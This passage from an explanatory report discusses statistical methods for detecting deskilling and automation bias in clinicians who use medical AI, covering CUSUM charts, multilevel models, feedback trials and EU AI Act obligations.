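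A larger fall is much easier to detect. If a doctor's ADR halved to 14.2%, a chart designed for that change would detect it after about 70 procedures, with the same rate of false alarms. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, set their charts for 45 French surgeons to detect a doubling or halving of serious complications. A hospital that used those settings for ADR would quickly detect a halving but could easily miss a fall of 6 points.

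Cordier and colleagues also found that surgeons had difficulty interpreting CUSUM totals. They therefore plot the number of complications minus the number expected, and use the CUSUM chart in the background to highlight periods when performance probably changed. An endoscopist would likewise learn more from "13 fewer patients with adenomas than expected" than from a CUSUM total of 3.02.

### Why one doctor's records are rarely enough

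The chart treats the usual rate of 28.4% as known, but for one doctor it usually isn't. The Polish doctors averaged 42 colonoscopies each before the AI arrived. If a doctor found adenomas in 28.4% of that many, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 42%. If it had always been 25.3%, the chart would give a false alarm about every 470 procedures instead of every 1,640. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) had a firmer baseline for the chart of newborn babies' health in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, because they set it from four years of births and then monitored the fifth. But their chart was for a maternity service, which has many more cases than one doctor.

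A comparison of two periods has to allow for uncertainty in both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from rate *p* to rate *q* at the usual 5% significance level, each period needs about

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

procedures. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, this is 7.85 × 0.377 / 0.0036, or about 820 unaided procedures in each period. At their pace, the Polish endoscopists would have needed five or six years per period.

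If a doctor's true adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell by 6 points, 42 procedures before the AI arrived and 34 after would give about a 9% chance of a statistically significant result. The margin of error on her change would be about 20 points either way. Budzyń and colleagues accordingly warn against reading much into individual results. They report that only four endoscopists had a higher ADR after the AI arrived, but even those four may not have escaped the effect. With so few procedures, about a quarter of doctors would appear to improve by chance even if everyone's true rate had fallen by exactly 6 points.

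Radiologists may read dozens of scans a day, so they accumulate enough cases sooner. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a radiologist's harmful switches have risen from 20% to 40% of the cases where she was right and the AI was wrong. By the same formula, it needs about 80 such cases in each period. If one case in ten is like this, she would have to record her first reading in about 800 cases per period, which might take only a few weeks. Verifying the outcomes would be harder, because the hospital doesn't know in advance which 80 cases it needs.

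### Combining records from several doctors

Hospitals can learn more from small numbers of procedures by analysing doctors together. If they just add up everyone's procedures, the ADR will change whenever doctors with high rates do a larger or smaller share of them. A multilevel model avoids this by giving each doctor her own usual rate and estimating how far doctors have moved from those rates.

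Budzyń and colleagues used a model of this kind, which allowed the endoscopists to start at different rates but estimated one shared change in the odds of finding an adenoma. It could therefore help show whether the group had changed, but not which doctors had changed most.

A more flexible model also lets the change differ between doctors. It then adjusts each doctor's result towards the group's average, by an amount that depends on how much data she has:

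estimated change = group's change + *B* × (her observed change − group's change)

*B* = variance of true changes between doctors / (that variance + variance due to chance in her result)

Suppose the group's ADR fell by 6 points, while one doctor's fell by 20. Suppose also that the true changes vary between doctors with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the chance error in her result has a standard deviation of 10. *B* is then 25 / (25 + 100), or 0.2, so her estimated fall is 6 + 0.2 × 14, or 8.8 points. If she had done 820 procedures in each period, *B* would be about 0.85 and her estimated fall would be almost 18 points.

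On average, these estimates are more accurate than the raw figures, and they stop a hospital from singling out a doctor who has mostly had bad luck. But if a doctor's performance really has fallen by 20 points, the estimate will miss most of the drop until she has done many more procedures. A hospital with a serious concern about one doctor would do better to give her a long test than to wait.

### Allowing for different patients

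Hospitals also have to allow for changes in case mix. If detection rates for patients aged 60 or over and for younger patients stayed at the levels in the Polish study, a fall in the older group's share from 52% to 30% would by itself lower the overall adenoma detection rate (ADR) from about 25.6% to 21.0%.

Risk adjustment replaces the single usual rate with an expected chance for each patient, *p*, based on age, sex and other known risks. The hospital also chooses the change in odds that it wants to detect, *R*. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, *R* is 0.73. The scores become

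- adenoma found: ln[*R* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)]
- no adenoma found: −ln(1 − *p* + *Rp*)

| Patient | Expected chance | Adenoma found | None found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 14.8% | −0.277 | +0.041 |
| 60 or over | 35.6% | −0.216 | +0.102 |

When a doctor finds no adenoma during a colonoscopy, the result now counts more than twice as much against them if the patient is older, because older patients are more likely to have one. The doctor also gets more credit for finding one in a younger patient.

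The adjustment works only for recorded risks, which is why it couldn't settle whether patients from the waiting lists explained the Polish decline. If a hospital calculates the expected chances from a period when doctors were already using AI, it will expect unaided doctors to do as well as doctors with AI, and the chart may signal even though nobody has lost any skill.

Even a chart that adjusts well for patient risk may need a new control limit when the mix of patients changes. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found that the mix considerably affected false alarms, which were more frequent when patients' average risk was lower.

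### Separating the AI from everything else

A CUSUM chart can help to date a change, but not explain it. To judge whether the AI's arrival had an effect, researchers can use an interrupted time series. They measure performance at regular intervals before and after the arrival, and fit

expected ADR = starting level + trend × months + jump after the AI arrives + change in trend × months since then

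The first two terms describe the course the adenoma detection rate would have followed without AI. A sudden effect of AI would appear as a jump in the rate, and a gradual loss of skill as a steeper decline.

A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from a trend that had already begun. The midpoints of two adjoining three-month periods are three months apart, so an ADR that was already falling by 2 percentage points a month would be 6 points lower in the second period even if the AI had no effect. The Polish records could not have ruled this out, because with about 265 colonoscopies a month across the four centres, three months of data can establish the earlier trend only to within about 4 points a month either way.

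Budzyń and colleagues chose short periods to leave less time for the doctors' skills to change for other reasons. This sensibly limits the effect of slow changes, but not of sudden ones, such as the suspension of the national screening programme. At least a year of monthly figures for each period would make the trend clearer and show whether the ADR dips every winter.

Even a long series can mislead if something else changes in the same month that the AI is introduced. A comparison group helps with this. Suppose the unaided ADR falls from 28% to 22% among doctors who have started to use AI, and from 28% to 25% among similar doctors who haven't. Three of the six points probably have some other cause. Because chance affects both groups, the hospital needs about twice as many procedures per group in each period to match the precision of a before-and-after comparison of one group.

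Hospitals that plan to give everyone AI can create a temporary comparison group by introducing it in stages. The four Polish centres all started within three weeks of each other, so anything else that affected Polish hospitals that winter affected all four at about the same point in the rollout. If two had started six months later, they could have served as the comparison group during those months.

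### Programmes that have tracked clinicians

The most detailed published example comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda introduced AI Consult, a language model that reads the clinician's notes during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red rating. The clinician has to acknowledge a red rating, which means a serious problem, but can leave the decision unchanged. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at 15 clinics in Nairobi for 11 weeks in early 2025. The study covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it.

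The tool also rated the notes of clinicians who didn't have access to it, without showing them the ratings, so Penda could count the red ratings they would have seen.

| Share of visits | With the tool, start | With the tool, end | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rating in any category was red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% throughout |
| Last rating in any category was red | 35–40% | 20% | about 40% at the end |

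The first row is close to a recorded first reading, because it measures what clinicians wrote before the tool responded. The paper concludes that they had learned to avoid common mistakes. Penda adjusted the tool's thresholds during the first month, which could have reduced red ratings by itself. But this explanation is unlikely, because the silent version would have changed in the same way and the comparison clinicians' rate stayed about the same.

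It is less clear what the clinicians had learned. Penda had set the tool to give a red rating when vital signs were missing, so some of the improvement may have come from clinicians filling in their notes more completely. They also still had the tool, and nobody tested how they would perform after losing it.

The second row has the same weakness as an agreement rate. Penda told clinicians how their share of visits left in red compared with their colleagues', and praised those who used the tool well. Among the clinicians who left the fewest visits in red, the share fell from 20% to zero. That drop is an improvement only if the tool was right. Independent physicians found a serious diagnostic error in 46% of the visits that ended with a red rating for diagnosis and in 21% of those that ended with a green one. The ratings were therefore informative, but a clinician who always changed her diagnosis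 until the red rating disappeared would sometimes have abandoned a sound one.

Besides using the ratings, Penda had the same physicians review a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main seven weeks of the study, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool, and treatment errors 13%. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Other programmes have followed fewer people or measured less.

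| Programme | Clinicians | Duration | What it tracked | Unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penda Health, Kenya | 106 | 11 weeks | Red ratings, errors found by reviewers | Only in clinicians who never had the tool |
| Luis and colleagues, UK | 8 | 3 months | Acceptance of the AI's output | No |
| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | 53 | 3 years | ADR with and without AI | Yes |

The Japanese centre's record is by far the longest, but *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* left out 13,245 of the 18,962 patients who had a colonoscopy there, including emergency cases and patients examined by novices. Its results therefore cover less than a third of the centre's colonoscopy patients and can't show how novices developed.

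*Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality* plotted CUSUM curves for beginners in a randomised trial with six trainees. The curves tracked cases with missed adenomas as the trainees gained experience, with and without AI. Such a trial can compare the two ways of working, but it doesn't follow trainees long enough to show how well they perform alone after a year with AI.

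Luis and colleagues describe three monitoring programmes in routine radiology. The Mayo Clinic runs daily, weekly and annual checks on how much staff use each AI tool, how it fails, whether its data have changed and what users think of it. Stanford monitors whether its AI systems work reliably, how well they perform and what effect they have. Unilabs, a European diagnostics company, also looks at how readers interact with the AI. As described, the first two programmes mainly monitor the software. A hospital could run similar checks for years without learning whether its radiologists still read images as well without AI.

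## Finding the cause of a change and responding to it

A hospital that keeps good records on its clinicians will eventually detect a change. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans in the first half of the year. In 100 of them, her first judgement is right and the AI is wrong, and she makes harmful switches in 20 of those 100. In the second half, she makes 40 in another 100 such cases. A rise from 20% to 40% is unlikely to be due to chance.

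She may have become careless, but there are at least four other explanations. The hospital should test those first, because retraining her would fix none of them.

| Possible cause | Pattern in the records | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data error | The rise starts when the hospital changes how it records or verifies cases | Have experts re-read the scans behind the switches |
| Changed case mix | There are more hard scans, but her rate is the same at each level of difficulty | Compare clear and blurred scans separately |
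| New model version | The rate jumps on the date of the update for everyone who uses the tool | Run the same old scans through both versions |
| Heavier workload | The rise is mostly on busy shifts, when she spends less time per scan | Compare her busy and quiet shifts |
| Change in the clinician | Her rate rises on easy scans and quiet shifts too, but her colleagues' rates don't | Talk to her and test her on archived cases |

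### Testing the causes in order

A data error can make a good decision look like a harmful switch. Suppose she sees no clot, the AI correctly flags one, and she changes her report. If the hospital wrongly records that there was no clot, the change will count as a harmful switch. In the first half of the year, she also accepted 90 of the 150 corrections the AI offered her. If 10% of the verified outcomes were wrong, 9 of those 90 would look like harmful switches, and her recorded rate would be about 26% instead of 20%. Her recorded rate would reach 40% only if four in ten outcomes were wrong, so the hospital can probably rule out this explanation. A fault that saved her "first" judgement after the AI's output appeared could distort the records more.

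Case mix could explain the whole rise. The table shows how often she switches when she is right and the AI is wrong.

| | Clear scans | Blurred scans | Share of blurred scans | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 10% | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| Second half, if only the case mix changed | 10% | 50% | 75% | 40% |
| Second half, if only her behaviour changed | 30% | 70% | 25% | 40% |

A new model version can increase harmful switches in two ways. If it makes more errors, the clinician will have more opportunities to follow them, but the share she follows need not change. Here she had 100 opportunities in both periods, so this doesn't explain the increase. The new version's errors could also be more convincing. In the chest imaging study by Song and colleagues, readers accepted wrong suggestions more often when the written reasons were better, and an effect of that size would raise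 a rate of 20% to about 30%.

The supplier of an online language model may change the model without renaming it. A hospital could detect this by giving the model the same cases every month, repeating each case several times because the answers vary even when the model hasn't changed.

AHRQ warns that automation bias is more likely under time pressure or a high workload. Hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' effort, but clinicians may save effort only by reviewing its output less carefully. A hospital that gives radiologists more scans because they now have AI could therefore cause a rise in automation bias. Busy shifts may also bring more emergencies, so any comparison with quieter shifts should use scans of similar difficulty.

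If none of these explanations fits, the radiologist herself has probably changed. One possible cause is automation complacency, which AHRQ describes as people monitoring a system poorly because it is usually reliable. But she may know of causes that aren't in the records, such as illness, a faulty screen or a manager who told her to stop overruling the AI.

The hospital should also check how her missed corrections changed. Suppose she now accepts 80% of the AI's correct advice when she is wrong, up from 60%. She gains 30 right answers and loses 20 through the additional harmful switches, so she is right in 10 more cases. She has become more willing to follow the AI, and her patients may be better off on balance.

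The NHS guidance reports a suggestion that investigators should look for cognitive biases when they analyse the causes of AI incidents. This could help, but Zwaan and colleagues found that specialists tend to see more biases in a case when they know the diagnosis was wrong. Investigators should therefore look for a pattern across many cases before they name a bias.

### Comparing her with colleagues

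If her colleagues' rates rose too, the cause is probably something they share, such as the software or the workload. Suppose ten colleagues, each with as many cases as she had, went from 20% to 32%. Then 12 points of her 20-point rise are probably shared, and the other 8 may be her own. The margin of error on those 8 points is about 13 points either way, so the hospital would have little evidence that she had changed more than her colleagues.

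When a hospital compares a radiologist with colleagues, it should use similar scans and shifts, because a radiologist who reads mostly emergency scans will look worse than one who reads routine follow-ups.

A shared rise also doesn't prove that the clinicians are working as carefully as before. If they all got the AI in the same month, they may all have become complacent at about the same time. Comparing them with colleagues who still use the old version of the software, or who started using AI later, can help to separate these explanations.

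### How much feedback helps

Once the hospital knows what has changed, it can tell the radiologist. In audit and feedback, someone measures a clinician's performance, compares it with a standard and gives the clinician the result. The latest Cochrane review of this method, *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2026), covers 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020.

In the trials, clinicians who received feedback followed the desired practice 6.2 percentage points more often on average than those who did not (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). This average gives more weight to larger trials. The median improvement was only 2.7 points, and a quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline. In many trials, clinicians also received teaching or reminders, which may account for some of the gain.

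Suppose feedback lowered the radiologist's rate of harmful switches by 6.2 points, from 40% to about 34%. To confirm this, the hospital would need about 950 cases from before the feedback and 950 from after it in which she was right and the AI was wrong. At her pace, collecting each set would take nearly five years, so a hospital can realistically measure the effect only across a group of clinicians.

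| Feature | Associated with larger effects | Not associated with larger effects |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A local champion whom the clinician already knows | |
| Data | The clinician's own results | Results for the team |
| Target | Top performers or a benchmark | The average of all colleagues |
| Frequency | | Repeated feedback, which had smaller effects |
| Form | Interactive, such as a conversation | Only written, or only a lecture |
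| Action plan | Specific steps for improvement | Writing the plan together with the clinician |

Feedback also worked better when clinicians had more room to improve. But most of these findings come from comparing different trials, so the features may not have caused the larger effects. For example, researchers may have repeated feedback mainly where the problem was hard to fix, which would make repetition look less useful than it is. Direct comparisons within trials support showing clinicians how they compare with colleagues and designing feedback to help them identify and act on the most important problems.

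The trials were most often about prescribing (47%) and test ordering (35%). The review's summary mentions none on AI-assisted work, and trials from before June 2020 can't have involved today's language models. Penda Health gave clinicians in Kenya feedback on how they responded to its AI's red ratings. This is closer to AI-assisted work, but Penda's study tested the tool, not the feedback.

Feedback to the radiologist should be based on verified outcomes rather than her agreement with the AI, and should cover both the wrong advice she followed and the correct advice she rejected. A senior colleague she trusts could show her that she followed 40% of the AI's wrong advice, while the best-performing quarter of her colleagues followed 15% and accepted as many correct suggestions as she did. They could look at some of the scans together and agree that she will measure any flagged clot on a blurred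 scan before changing her report.

### Matching the response to the cause

| Cause | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts too much wrong advice | Practice with seeded errors and feedback | Reasoned proposal; trials have measured the harm from seeded errors, not whether practice reduces it |
| She misses too many corrections | Feedback on how often she and the AI are right when they disagree | Partly tested; feedback works in other areas of medicine, but not clearly for this error |
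| She has lost skill | Regular cases without AI | Reasoned proposal; surgeons recovered when they returned to practice after a long absence |
| The tool has changed | Correct it, restore the old version or warn its users | Reasoned proposal as a way to reduce harmful switches |
| Her workload has grown | Fewer scans per shift, or checks only on important conflicts | Reasoned proposal; experiments on time pressure had mixed results |

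No published trial appears to have first identified the cause of clinicians' errors and then tested whether a response matched to that cause works better than a general one. The pairings of cause and response are sensible, but some are weaker than they seem.

Accuracy figures alone may not persuade a clinician to accept more corrections, since the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had such figures and still gave the AI little weight. Feedback on her own disagreements with the AI might work better, and it should be broken down by type of case. If she sees that the AI was right in 80% of disagreements about small clots but 30% of those about blurred scans, she can learn when to trust it. An overall figure of 60% would only lead her to accept more advice of every kind.

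Working on cases without AI at regular intervals would help most if the clinician has lost skill through lack of practice. If she has got used to waiting for the AI's marks, a few such cases may restore her attention but not change what she does when the AI is on. In either case, someone has to review her answers, or she may practise the same mistakes.

Of the possible responses, correcting the tool depends least on human behaviour, because it can reduce harmful switches in clinicians' decisions even if they check its advice no more carefully than before. But the hospital should check that the correction doesn't create new errors elsewhere. It should also tell clinicians what has changed, because otherwise they may keep distrusting the tool for a fault it no longer has.

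Hospitals can easily overestimate how well their response worked. Suppose 20 clinicians all have a true harmful-switch rate of 30%, and each has 50 cases where a switch is possible. By chance, the worst measured rate among them will typically be about 42%. If the hospital gives only that clinician feedback, their measured rate will probably return to about 30% even if the feedback does nothing. This apparent improvement is about twice the average effect in the Cochrane review. A hospital could avoid this mistake by giving everyone feedback in random order over several months and comparing those who have had it with those still waiting.

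### Who should see the records

The NHS guidance suggests keeping a record of the clinician's first assessment, the AI's prediction and the final decision. It lists several uses for this record, including feedback and learning, but also internal investigations and legal proceedings after a serious error. These uses conflict, because clinicians who fear an investigation may change what they record.

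A radiologist could protect herself by looking at the AI's output before entering her "first" judgement. Suppose she does this in half of the cases where she would have made a harmful switch, and enters the AI's wrong answer from the start. The record then shows that she and the AI made the same error in those cases. Her recorded harmful switches fall from 40 to 20, but just as many patients get a wrong report.

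The hospital may notice that the errors clinicians share with the AI have risen by 20 while total errors have stayed the same. It could respond by making the software hide the AI's output until a clinician has entered an answer, but the software can't stop her from entering a vague one.

The main argument for keeping feedback confidential is Greengrass's point that the records are useful only if clinicians can be honest in them. A clinician is also more likely to discuss her mistakes with a colleague who can't discipline her. And her results are often too uncertain to justify disciplining her, as the comparison with her colleagues shows.

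The argument for giving employers or regulators access is that patients need protection from a clinician who has become unsafe. If only she and a trusted colleague know that she can no longer read scans reliably, they may be slow to act. Employers also control the software and the workload, so they need to know when these are causing errors. A patient harmed by a wrong report has a strong interest in learning how the clinician and the AI reached it.

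A hospital could meet many of these needs by giving managers only group results and sharing each clinician's individual results only with that clinician and a senior colleague. In a small department, however, managers may be able to identify individuals from the group results. The hospital would also need a rule, agreed in advance, for when the senior colleague must report a serious concern. The report could lead to a separate test on archived cases, so that managers wouldn't base a decision about the clinician's job on her private notes.

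This proposed compromise still needs testing. The hospital shouldn't promise complete secrecy, because a court may be able to order it to hand over the records.

### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU's AI Act of 2024 explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14 requires developers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor how the systems operate, and to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

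Most medical AI will fall under these rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a medical device counts as high-risk if it uses AI and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. This includes most diagnostic imaging and clinical decision support software. A general-purpose chatbot whose developer doesn't offer it for medical use may fall outside the definition, even if doctors use it for diagnosis.

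The rules for medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the new date and left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. It also set a date of 2 December 2027 for another group of high-risk systems, whose uses the Act lists separately.

Systems already on the market before August 2028 are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore use older software for years without these duties applying.

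Organisations that use AI already have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Before the Digital Omnibus softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. A hospital could probably meet the current duty by offering a course, without testing whether the course reduces errors.

The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that overlap between the AI Act and device law, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament must approve the committee's position before negotiating with the member states' governments. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), Germany's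 TÜV association, which represents testing and certification companies, warns against taking medical devices out of the AI Act.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a hospital to measure its clinicians' performance over time. Article 14 covers how developers design and supply the system, and the monitoring in Article 26 covers how the system operates. Automatic logs may record what the AI displayed, but they don't have to include a clinician's first judgement or the verified outcome. Six months of logs would also not be enough to compare the two halves of the radiologist's year.

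Official health guidance also doesn't include such a requirement. AHRQ warns US health organisations about automation bias and deskilling but doesn't require them to measure either. The NHS guidance, last reviewed in April 2023, comes closer because it recommends keeping the first judgement, but it doesn't require hospitals to track each clinician's results. General rules on professional appraisal may still require hospitals to review their doctors' performance, whether or not they use AI.
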